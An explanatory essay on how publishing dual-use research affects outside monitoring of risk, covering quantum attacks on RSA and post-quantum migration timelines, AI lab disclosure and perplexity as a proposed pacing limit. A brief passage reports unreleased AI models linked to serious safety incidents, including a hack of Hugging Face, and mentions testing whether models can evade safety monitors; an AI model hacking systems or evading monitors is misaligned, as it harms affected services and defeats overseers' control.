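# Whether open publication of dual-use research helps or hinders the monitoring of risk

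## Dual-use research, publication and what monitors need to know

Dual-use research is research whose results can directly serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Evans, Selgelid and Simpson (2022), in *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*, give the usual example from biology, which is that work towards a life-saving vaccine might also help someone engineer a pathogen for an attack. The discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 made both power stations and bombs possible. Publishing a way to break a cipher warns the people who rely on it, but also helps anyone who wants to read their messages. AI research also produces dual-use tools. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AI company's researchers used one of its models to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms, a skill that is equally useful for breaking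 codes and repairing them.

Scientists and governments have long disputed whether to publish dual-use research, mostly by weighing the risk of misuse against medical or technical benefits. Publication also affects risk monitoring, which means tracking how near a harmful capability is, checking estimates of its danger, and detecting its use, so that defences are ready in time. Much of this work falls to outsiders, who are neither in the group that made a discovery nor officially briefed on it. They include independent scientists, defenders, journalists and most governments, and they depend on what the discoverers release. The same release may give an attacker uplift, which is the increase in the ability to cause harm that information or a tool provides. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. A fact that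 creates such a risk can also warn people of a danger.

### Four monitoring tasks

Monitors do four different jobs, and one publication may help with some of them and be useless for the rest.

Monitors track progress towards a capability by watching for milestones, which are demonstrated steps that outsiders can recognise and date. The public learns of a result some time after the group that obtained it, and this delay is called the publication lag.

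Timing the response means comparing two periods. Warning time runs from the day outsiders learn of a milestone to the arrival of the dangerous capability. Response time is how long defenders need, once warned, to put protection in place. Suppose the capability arrives *C* years after a group reaches the milestone, and the group waits *L* years before publishing. For defenders who learn of it only from the publication, the warning time is

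*W* = *C* − *L*

and they are ready if *W* is at least as long as their response time. Each year of silence takes a year off the warning, unless the silence also slows the people building the capability and so lengthens *C*. On this count a delay buys safety only if it holds attackers back by more than its own length, and nobody can observe that quantity directly.

Laboratories, vendors and officials all issue estimates of how close a danger is. Outsiders who want to know whether an estimate is too high or too low have to redo the calculations behind it.

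Detecting misuse means noticing that someone is preparing or using the capability. A public-health laboratory that knows which mutations help a virus spread can look for them in samples. Supporters of two contested bird flu papers made this argument for publishing them in 2012.

### Quantum code-breaking

Quantum code-breaking is an unusually clear example of these problems, because the attack has been public for three decades, no machine can carry it out yet, and the defence takes years to install.

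The target is public-key encryption, which lets two parties who have never met communicate securely. Each user has a public key, open to everyone, and a private key. Working out the private key from the public one means reversing a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to undo. *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026), a post by the quantum computer company Alice & Bob, lists websites, banking, software updates and digital signatures among the things that public-key encryption protects. In RSA, the hard problem is to recover two large prime numbers from their product, which in RSA-2048 has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. In elliptic curve cryptography (ECC), which also protects Bitcoin, the problem is to find a secret number that links two points on a curve.

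Public-key systems are used for key establishment and digital signatures. In key establishment, two computers agree on a secret key, which they then use to encrypt their traffic. With a digital signature, a sender proves that a message or software update is authentic.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both hard problems quickly. For factoring, it works by finding a repeating pattern. To factor 15, take a smaller number such as 7 and write down the remainders when its successive powers are divided by 15: 7, 4, 13, 1, and then 7 again. The pattern repeats every four steps. Halve the four, raise 7 to the power 2 to get 49, and look at the numbers on either side. The first, 48, shares the factor 3 with 15, and the second, 50, shares the factor 5. In general, if the powers of *a* repeat every *r* steps on division by *N*, and *r* is even, then *N* divides

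(*a*^(*r*/2) − 1)(*a*^(*r*/2) + 1)

and the two brackets usually hold one prime factor each. When they do not, one tries another *a*. For RSA-2048 the period *r* is so long that no ordinary computer could step through it. A quantum computer can act on a combination of all the exponents at once and use interference to bring out the period, after which an ordinary computer finishes the job. A related procedure finds the secret number in ECC. By the account in Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers*, problems that might occupy classical computers for billions of years would fall in minutes to a large enough quantum machine.

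The difficult part is determining how large the quantum computer must be. A physical qubit is one error-prone hardware unit, such as a superconducting circuit or a single atom held in a laser beam. A logical qubit is a reliable unit built from many physical ones, which store information redundantly so that the machine can find and fix errors. With the surface code, the best-understood method, one logical qubit takes a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits. Newer codes need far fewer. Quanta Magazine's *New Advances Bring the Era of Quantum Computers Closer Than Ever* describes a design from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) that uses four atoms per logical qubit but has not been built.

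The other requirement is the gate count, the number of elementary operations on a few qubits, called gates, that an algorithm needs. Breaking RSA-2048 takes billions of them. The gate count determines how reliable each logical operation has to be. A computation with a billion gates will probably fail unless each gate errs less than about once in a billion tries, while physical qubits err something like once in a thousand. The gate count also affects the running time. A billion steps one after another take about twelve days at a millisecond each and about seventeen minutes at a microsecond each.

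A resource estimate combines these pieces to calculate how large a machine an attack would need and how long it would have to run. A larger machine needs less time. Physics World reports that Oratomic, a company the Caltech team founded, calculated in 2026 that 10,000 physical qubits would break RSA-2048 in 120 years and 100,000 would do it in 97 days. In October, the company Alice & Bob put the requirement at 22,593 qubits and three days, using cat qubits, whose design suppresses one of the two main kinds of error (Ivezic, 2026, *Alice & Bob*). For comparison, Google's Willow processor has 105 physical qubits. A Caltech laboratory has held 6,100 atoms in an array but has not computed with them.

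The defence is post-quantum migration, the replacement of encryption that quantum computers could break with encryption designed to resist them. Choosing the new algorithms alone took eight years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked cryptographers for candidates in 2016 and published its first standards in 2024. Installing them is slower. NIST (2025) points out that algorithms sit in protocols, applications, hardware, firmware and infrastructure, and organisations have to change them without interrupting operations. Many organisations do not know everywhere their algorithms are used. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to inventory their public-key algorithms and deal with equipment that cannot be patched.

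Official timetables reflect this. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, requires federal agencies to move their most important civilian systems to post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. It gives officials 270 days just to describe what a "cryptographic bill of materials", a standard list of the cryptography inside a product, should contain. The budget office's wider schedule has five phases and runs to 2035, according to HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration*. Google has set itself a 2029 deadline.

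Even the early dates may be too late for secrets that must be kept for a long time. The White House order cites the risk that adversaries collect encrypted information now and decrypt it once they have a quantum computer. Forging a signature requires having the computer at the time of the forgery, but an attacker who has recorded a message can decrypt it later.

### How much a publication reveals

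A group can choose how much of a result to publish. It can reveal only that the result exists, add a headline number, such as how many qubits an attack would need, or explain the method. The fullest disclosure is to release the working code, the AI model or the material itself, such as a virus sample. The four monitoring tasks rely on different levels of disclosure.

| Task | What outsiders usually need | What goes wrong with less |
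| --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking progress | Existence, date, and a headline number with its assumptions | They cannot compare one result with the last |
| Timing the response | The same, and early | Defenders start late, or on the wrong systems |
| Checking estimates | The method, or a proof that covers part of it | They have to take the discoverers' word |
| Detecting misuse | The particular features to look for, sometimes a sample or working code | They know of a danger but cannot recognise it |

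Knowing only that a finding exists gives monitors little to work with, as an episode in November 2026 illustrates. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, recounts how a newspaper report that AI laboratories were holding back significant cryptographic findings set off a weekend of speculation that one of the laboratories could break widely used encryption. On the Monday, Anthropic published the papers, which describe a quantum attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two of the new post-quantum standards.

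Access to the method let cryptographers estimate how much computation the attack would need. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement from a panel of 21 specialists, puts the requirement for attacking even the smallest versions of the standards far above 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. The attack gains its advantage as one size parameter grows, but the standards fix that parameter at 256. The panel expects improvements to the attack but does not know whether they will ever make it practical, and it recommends continuing the migration. Publication was not solely responsible for this quick correction, since Anthropic had sent drafts to several of the panel's members two weeks earlier.

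A headline number is more useful than a rumour if it is reported with its conditions. Someone who heard only that 10,000 qubits suffice for RSA-2048 would not know that the attack would take 120 years. A published paper also does not always contain the whole method. The Caltech paper leaves some error-correction steps vague, including some that its most optimistic projections depend on, and Quanta Magazine notes that outside researchers therefore cannot fully evaluate the claims. Some releases fall between two levels of disclosure. When Google announced a more efficient attack on ECC in 2026, it withheld the quantum circuits and published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement it proves.

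Monitors could also use information about failed attacks, which no version of the scale includes, because an unbroken cipher is reassuring only if someone competent has tried hard to break it. The Cryptography Incident Review Group asks AI laboratories to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

A group decides whom to tell first as well as how much to reveal. In coordinated disclosure, it first tells those who can fix a flaw, then publishes after an agreed period. Anthropic's researchers used AI to find attacks, including one on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. Anthropic told the scheme's designers in June 2026 and the public on 28 July. Staged release applies a similar idea to a technology. Its makers release it in steps, leaving time between them to watch for harm.

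### How openness became the American default

US policy leaves most of these choices to researchers. During the Cold War, officials worried that the Soviet Union was profiting from American science, and a National Academies panel examined the question in the Corson report of 1982. President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, bars officials from limiting how scientists carry out or report unclassified, federally funded research unless a statute allows it. The government therefore has few options between classifying a piece of work and leaving it alone. As Michael Imperiale and David Relman recall in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the Corson panel had set out criteria for a grey area of research that was neither plainly open nor plainly secret and might need some limit, including voluntary withholding by the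 researcher. Export controls do little to fill the gap, because the main US rules exempt unclassified results once they are properly published.

Biology got its own version of the policy in 2004, when the National Research Council published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, known as the Fink report after its chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink. By Evans and colleagues' account, the Council accepted that there was a prima facie case for government censorship, but concluded that censorship would hold back biology and its benefits too much and that policymakers should rely on scientists to govern themselves. A test came in 2005, when *Science* was about to print a paper on the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. A new federal advisory board on biosecurity voted unanimously for publication. The journal's editor, Donald Kennedy, said he would have printed the paper even if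 the board had voted against it. The board later acknowledged that the government has no authority to order cuts in a paper it does not own or control.

### The disagreement

Those who favour restriction start from the worst case. Evans and colleagues imagine a laboratory finding an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and untreatable as smallpox. Publishing the method could be catastrophic and could not be undone. Insisting on publication even then would mean believing that the benefits of open science outweigh any possible harm, which they call implausible. They also doubt that scientists are the right judges, because assessing the threat may require classified information and because both careers and journal profits depend on publishing. Governments could instead limit such findings to the people who strictly need them to develop protection, in which case monitoring would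 continue with fewer people. Imperiale has suggested a milder measure, temporarily slowing access to dangerous information.

Defenders of openness answer that nobody knows how to run the restricted list. Philip Campbell, speaking for *Nature* to the National Academies committee in 2016, asked who would hold the data, who would decide who could see it, and how a university or public-health laboratory could keep it confidential. *Nature* had decided in 2012 not to redact key findings or send them only to chosen recipients. Campbell argued that redaction disables peer review and later research, and that a field grows weaker if nobody tests whether its results can be reproduced. For monitors, this means an error in a danger estimate may go uncorrected because nobody on the restricted list is able to spot it.

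Other participants in the same discussions observed that foreign laboratories now fund and publish comparable work, and that keeping a danger secret can become a substitute for doing something about it. Secrecy also may not last, because another group may find a withheld result independently. The quantum physicist Scott Aaronson raised this about Google's circuits, saying that once other groups know a smaller circuit exists, they may soon find it. Evans and colleagues support some censorship but take seriously the political objection that repressive governments routinely justify silencing people by pointing to the dangers of what they say. An agency that decides for itself what is dangerous, with no oversight, therefore creates a different kind of risk, and it could also hide a danger that embarrassed it.

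The argument from each side's best example does not easily apply to the other side's example. The smallpox example depends on the assumptions that a small group can build the protection and that an attacker lacks little besides the recipe. In quantum code-breaking, an attacker who has read every paper still lacks the computer, and the people who must act include everyone who runs a server, too many to brief in confidence.

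## How outsiders track progress from published results

Research groups publish results, outsiders arrange them by date into a series, forecasters extend the series, and the people responsible for the threatened systems set a deadline for protecting them. An early mistake carries through to the deadline, so it matters what the numbers in the series measure.

### Five estimates for RSA-2048

Outsiders usually track progress in quantum code-breaking by the number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048. Eichinger, who writes a newsletter on quantum computing, starts the series at a billion, a figure that goes back to work by Austin Fowler and colleagues in 2012. Craig Gidney of Google and Martin Ekerå lowered the number to 20 million in 2019, and Gidney lowered it to under one million in 2025. In February 2026, Webster and colleagues published a design that needs slightly fewer than 100,000.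 A month later, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*, by Cain, Xu and colleagues (2026) from the company Oratomic, reduced the number by roughly another factor of ten.

These estimates assume different machines and very different running times.

| Published | Physical qubits | Running time | Assumed machine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2012 | About 1 billion | About a day | Surface code on a flat grid |
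| 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Surface code on a flat grid, 1-microsecond cycle |
| 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as 2019 |
| February 2026 | 98,000 | About a month | Denser codes with longer connections, 1-microsecond cycle |
| March 2026, smallest design | 11,033 | More than a century | Movable atoms, very dense codes, 1-millisecond cycle |
| March 2026, fastest design | About 102,000 | 97 days | Same, with many operations in parallel |

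A cycle is one round of error checks across the machine, and a logical operation takes several cycles. The 10,000 in the paper's title is rounded from 9,739, the number of qubits in the smallest design for ECC with 256-bit keys.

Gidney's 2025 estimate assumes the same hardware as the 2019 one and needs a twentieth of the qubits, but the computation may take a week instead of eight hours. The total is 160 million qubit-hours for 2019 and at most 168 million for 2025. Much of the reduction in qubits therefore comes from allowing a longer run. The reduction should still concern defenders, because builders struggle to make these machines larger and an attacker can usually wait a week.

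The drop from 98,000 to 11,033 is harder to interpret because it compares two kinds of hardware. Superconducting chips might complete a cycle in a microsecond, while machines that hold single atoms in laser beams are about a thousand times slower. Cain and colleagues also list earlier estimates for a millisecond cycle, which make a fairer comparison. A 2025 design needed 19 million qubits for about a week, and a version of the February 2026 design needed 1.1 million for a year. Their own fastest design needs 102,000 for 97 days. So for atoms, the number of qubits needed fell by a factor of nearly 200 in about a year, but the running time became about 14 times longer. The March paper did not change the RSA-2048 figure for superconducting chips.

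Cain and colleagues' design needs fewer physical qubits because of its error-correcting code. The surface code uses hundreds of physical qubits for each logical one, while one of the codes in their design stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 physical ones, or between three and four each. Such a code needs connections between distant qubits, which are possible with atoms because lasers can move them during the computation. But it is difficult to operate on one logical qubit in a crowded block without disturbing the rest. The design therefore keeps the data in the large block, transfers a few logical qubits at a time to a smaller "processor" block, computes there, and transfers them back. The smallest design would take more than a century because it does this one operation at a time.

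The 97-day design runs up to 1,160 operations at once. It relies on codes that the authors had not yet published and assumes that a parallel technique will work at this scale. The authors call the estimate preliminary. All the designs also assume the one-millisecond cycle, but in a recent experiment on a smaller machine, the cycle took several milliseconds.

An outsider has to decide which estimates belong on the same chart. Samuel Jaques, who maintains a public chart of progress in quantum computing, still bases it on the surface code because experiments with the denser codes lag well behind. He warns that this judgement could easily be wrong within a year. In October 2026, Alice & Bob published an estimate for a machine that would need twice as many qubits as Oratomic's minimum but would finish in three days. On a chart of qubit counts alone, the danger would seem to have receded.

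### From a series to a deadline

A simple forecast extends the average rate of improvement. The requirement fell from a billion qubits to 20 million in seven years, a factor of about 1.75 a year, and then to one million in six years, a factor of about 1.65 a year. Extending that trend in mid-2025 would have put the requirement at 100,000 qubits in 2029 or early 2030. Webster and colleagues reached that figure in February 2026. A jump like this can use up most of the warning time expected from a smooth trend.

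How much a forecaster should revise a forecast after such a result depends on what the forecast already assumed. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson guessed that the February paper might bring the date forward by a few months, and was unsure even of that. He had already expected better error-correcting codes to reduce the number of qubits needed. He also worried that the new codes would be harder to implement than the surface code, especially on superconducting chips, so engineering delays might offset some of the benefit of using fewer qubits.

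Forecasters also need a second data series that tracks existing machines. Cain and colleagues report that experimenters have run error-corrected operations on up to 500 atomic qubits and made an array of 360,000 laser traps, which do not yet hold atoms. Caltech's 6,100-atom array falls between the two in size. These are three different achievements, and choosing the largest number would make the attack look imminent. An outsider would want to see one machine that combines all three with low enough error rates, which nobody has demonstrated. Quanta Magazine nevertheless described the March results as consistent with some physicists' existing suspicion that powerful machines may be years rather than decades away.

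Setting the deadline is a separate judgement. A cautious organisation plans for the earliest plausible date rather than the most likely one, because migrating too late exposes everything the old encryption protected, while migrating too early only wastes some money. It must also allow time for the migration itself. Google cited progress in quantum hardware, error correction and the resource estimates for factoring when it set its 2029 target, so the published estimates played a direct part in the decision. But Google also builds quantum computers, and one of its researchers wrote or co-wrote two of the five estimates, so the target may partly reflect unpublished knowledge. Outsiders can therefore treat the date as evidence about the danger as well as a plan for dealing with it.

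### The public record as a lower bound

A published attack shows that a certain number of qubits is enough, but it doesn't rule out an attack that needs fewer. Groups that keep their results private can still read the open literature and add to it, so the best capability anywhere is at least as good as the best published one, assuming the published result is correct. The lowest published qubit count is therefore the most that the best-informed attacker would need.

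The size of the gap depends on the publication lag and on the speed of progress. If the requirement falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the best group publishes *L* years late, then

public figure = *g*^*L* × true figure

A publication delay that hardly matters when progress is slow can badly mislead outsiders when progress speeds up. If the number of qubits needed for an attack falls tenfold each year and results are published a year late, the public estimate is ten times too high. Outsiders would believe an attack needs 100,000 qubits when the best group already knows how to do it with 10,000. At the slower pace of 2012 to 2025, the same delay would have made the estimate only about 1.7 times too high.

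Delays in publishing hardware results add to the error. Suppose that the best machine has just reached 10,000 qubits, that machines triple in size every year, and that their builders also publish a year late. Outsiders see a requirement of 100,000 qubits and a machine of about 3,300, and conclude that the machine is still thirty times too small. If they know both rates of progress, they will calculate that a machine will be large enough in a year. One already is, so in this example their forecast of the attack is off by exactly the length of the delay.

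Outsiders cannot measure *L* directly. University groups often post a result soon after they have it, while an intelligence agency may never do so. Past openness is also a weak guide to the future, because researchers may change their minds as the danger gets closer. In the post on the February estimate, Aaronson wondered if quantum computing researchers should start discussing whether to keep publishing work of this kind. After the March papers, Aaronson's *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools* compared the situation with nuclear physics in 1940, when scientists withheld a calculation about the bomb only a year after publishing openly on fission. The cryptographers and security specialists whom Aaronson most respected rejected the comparison. They told him that their field had decades of experience with this question and that the answer was to publish. They thought people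 who still used vulnerable systems might need to be frightened by the results.

Cain and colleagues conclude that a code-breaking quantum computer that uses atoms as qubits could be built, though only with substantial development work, and that this shows the importance of moving widely used systems to post-quantum standards. They also present the results as evidence that atoms are a leading platform for quantum computing. Oratomic, which is in that business, has good reason to announce a low qubit count but less reason to publish the engineering details that would let outsiders, including competitors, see how close it is to building the machine.

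The paper's authors also expect much larger gains in speed than in qubit count. They think denser codes could perhaps halve the number of qubits again, but larger savings would probably require better algorithms and more accurate hardware. Better error correction and circuits could cut running times by more than a factor of ten, and faster measurement and movement of atoms might eventually bring them down to hours or minutes. If they are right, outsiders should track running time as well as qubit count, because the qubit count will level off just as the attack becomes practical.

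### AI models outside the public record

In AI, the published record consists largely of the models themselves. Outsiders test each model a company releases and add its scores and release date to a series. This works only for released models. The Axios article *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported in November 2026, based on more than two dozen sources, that both companies had models far more powerful than any they had released. It also reported that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models, the most capable ones, for internal use only.

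The sources are anonymous, but public results support their claim about capability. A mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Mills also attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, including a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In such cases outsiders learn about a capability from what the model has done, but they learn little about when the company first had it or what else the model can do.

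A laboratory can also use an unreleased model to do research on the next one, so the gap between public and private capability may widen without the public seeing any change. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe" and that the company is responsible for how it uses models itself.

Companies could make up for this by describing what they have not released, but most disclose little even about the models they sell. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has scored major AI developers on 100 indicators of openness since 2023. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score fell to 40, from 58 the year before. Developers were most secretive about training data and training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model. The fall does not cleanly measure how their behaviour changed, because the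 researchers made several indicators stricter and scored companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and xAI for the first time, according to the project's summary page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The low score is more informative than the drop, since compute is one of the main quantities outsiders use to estimate what a laboratory can build.

*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed training most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Better algorithms made up the difference, so anyone who judged the company's progress by its computing power missed the main source of that progress.

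The law now requires some reporting. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and to report serious incidents involving them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also send a state office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries cover models missing from the public record, but they go to officials, so independent scientists and most governments learn nothing from them directly.

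California also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic's figures cover every stage of training that the law counts, most of the models the company released in 2026 fall below that threshold. Legislators chose a threshold that outsiders could understand and companies could calculate, but algorithmic progress may already allow developers to train capable models without reaching it.

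### Perplexity as a public measure of progress

In November 2026 OpenAI published a series of its own. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Language models work through text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If a model gives the tokens that actually occur the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, ..., *p*ₙ, its log-perplexity, also called its loss, is

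loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score ln 2, or about 0.69. A lower score means better prediction. Developers measure this after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, and before the later stages that teach it to solve problems and act as an assistant.

OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) soon fitted two straight lines to the data. It was written for METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. A fall from GPT-4o's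 loss of about 0.90 in 2024 to 0.70 would take nine years at the earlier rate and about fifteen months at the later one.

The level matters because Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he admits he does not know what those capabilities will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they will not cross until they can better understand and monitor their models. Publishing the figures shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki judged that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this drawback.

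The trend may be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the test sample is small, that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend in the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation, but nobody outside OpenAI can rerun the test to check.

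Loss per token is even less reliable for comparing models from different companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens, its loss per token is 1.0, and if the other splits it into 130, its loss per token is 0.77. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could solve much of the comparison problem with a shared test set.

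On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he objected to basing a limit on it, arguing that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that developers can game it, and that a cap on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error.

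Kaplan's evidence for the first objection includes OpenAI's models. Faisal gives the figures, using scores from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Three models with nearly the same loss differ by 22 points, and the one that predicts text best scores lowest. A limit on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly identical losses but score 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to put a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound, so perplexity has the same weakness as the rest of the public record. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing that pretraining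 hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Someone tracking only that measure would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov, an outsider, estimates how much progress perplexity fails to capture. TheTest models have published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can test them. Among reasoning models with the same base perplexity, capability rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov is not sure of, roughly half of the progress would continue under a perplexity cap. This calculation is possible only because some companies release their weights.

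Any number that has consequences can be gamed. Larsen and colleagues note that a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity, because it would give some of the text a probability of zero. Auditors would catch that, but they might struggle to spot an unusual way of dividing text or a training set that happens to worsen the score. They also point out that under a cap, researchers would go on finding better training methods without using them, so the measured loss would stay flat while the ability to lower it quickly grew unnoticed. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal as a first standard that developers could improve.

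Faisal reports that, instead of a single cap, Kaplan wants developers to score models after all training is finished, check whether the models can evade systems that monitor them for unsafe behaviour, and track how much AI is accelerating its own development. Anthropic has begun to publish figures on this acceleration. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which it published in September 2026, estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations verify such numbers, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They could examine models that the public cannot use, but everyone else would still depend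 on what they report.

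## How the time between milestones changes the warning

Outsiders may read a milestone correctly and still have too little time to act on it. The gap *C* between milestone and capability, minus the publication lag *L*, has to be at least the response time *R*:

*C* − *L* ≥ *R*

Suppose results are published one year after a milestone and outside defenders need three years to respond. If the capability arrives five years after the milestone, defenders get four years' warning and finish a year early. If it arrives after two years, they get one year's warning and finish two years late. Immediate publication in the second case would make them one year late instead of two, halving the time their systems are exposed.

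The condition is stricter for information that has to stay secret for years, since attackers may already be recording it. The standard way of putting this comes from the cryptographer Michele Mosca. Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, compared three periods: the *x* years for which information must stay secret, the *y* years that migration takes, and the *z* years until a machine can break the encryption. There is a problem if

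*x* + *y* > *z*

Someone who sends a message under the old encryption on the last day of the migration, *y* years from now, needs it to stay secret for another *x* years, until *x* + *y* years from now. If the machine arrives before then, the attacker can read the message while it still needs to be secret.

Mosca counts from today. If we count from the milestone instead, the warning time has to cover the response time plus the time the secret must last. The five-year gap that looked comfortable then protects only secrets that expire within a year. Secrets that must last ten years would need a gap of fourteen. With four years' warning, an attacker who recorded a message on the day of publication could read it before the end of the five years it must stay secret, however fast the migration goes.

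In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Filippo Valsorda (2026), who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, counts 33 months from April 2026 to Google's 2029 deadline. He wants software to start warning users now about any key exchange without post-quantum protection, because it is very hard to be sure that every secret in a connection or a file will stop mattering within three years.

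### Long lulls and sudden jumps

The reasoning so far assumes that *C* is known. In practice, outsiders guess it from the recent pace of progress, which is a poor guide if progress is slow for years and then very fast. *Quantum Error Correction goes FOOM* (Gidney, 2025) argues that progress in error correction follows this pattern.

His example is the repetition code, which stores one ordinary bit, a 0 or a 1, across many qubits so that the majority can outvote the ones that flip by mistake. The time the bit survives follows the formula

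lifetime = *k* × *λ*^*q*

where *q* is the number of physical qubits, *λ* measures their quality and *k* is a starting constant. If *λ* is 2, each extra qubit doubles the lifetime. Gidney then supposes that the number of qubits doubles every year. With *k* set at one microsecond for illustration, the result is as follows.

| Year | Qubits | Lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 2 microseconds |
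| 1 | 2 | 4 microseconds |
| 2 | 4 | 16 microseconds |
| 3 | 8 | 256 microseconds |
| 4 | 16 | 66 milliseconds |
| 5 | 32 | 72 minutes |
| 6 | 64 | 585,000 years |

After four years of work, the bit still lasts less than a tenth of a second, but two years later its lifetime is no longer a limitation.

Gidney compares this with real experiments by John Martinis's group, which was at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2014 and later at Google.

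| Year | Qubits | Half-life of the stored bit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 9 | About 100 microseconds |
| 2021 | 21 | 3 milliseconds |
| 2023 | 51 | 300 milliseconds |
| 2024 | 59 | 2 hours |

The shape is right, but the last jump had a different cause. Between 2023 and 2024 the half-life grew by a factor of 24,000 while the group added only eight qubits, which at *λ* = 2 would account for a factor of 256. Most of the rest came from fixing a fault. In 2023 cosmic rays and other high-energy impacts intermittently disabled the whole chip, and redundancy doesn't help when every copy fails together. A change to the chip's design, called gap engineering, prevented most of these failures. Gidney thinks that without the impacts the 2023 lifetime would already have been too long to measure.

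He calls such obstacles hurdles. Each one limits the lifetime, however many qubits the builders add. Another is leakage, in which a superconducting qubit absorbs too much energy and enters a state that is neither 0 nor 1. Leaked qubits accumulate until they ruin the computation, so the machine needs a way to reset them. The power supply is a more mundane hurdle, because without backup generators no qubit can outlast the interval between power cuts. Whenever engineers remove a hurdle, the lifetime jumps to the limit set by the next one. So an outsider who knew from the publication why the 2023 result fell short of the formula had better warning than one who only plotted the lifetimes.

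A repetition code protects an ordinary bit but worsens a second kind of quantum error, the phase flip. A code-breaking machine needs something like the surface code, which handles both kinds. In the surface code, quadrupling the number of physical qubits squares the error rate of the logical qubit. The best experiment in 2024 had an error rate of one in a thousand per round of checks. If no hurdle intervened, one quadrupling would make that one in a million, a second would make it one in a trillion, and a third would give a half-life of about 30 billion years. A billion-gate computation needs an error rate of one in a billion, so on this arithmetic the second quadrupling alone would take a logical qubit from far too unreliable to more than reliable enough.

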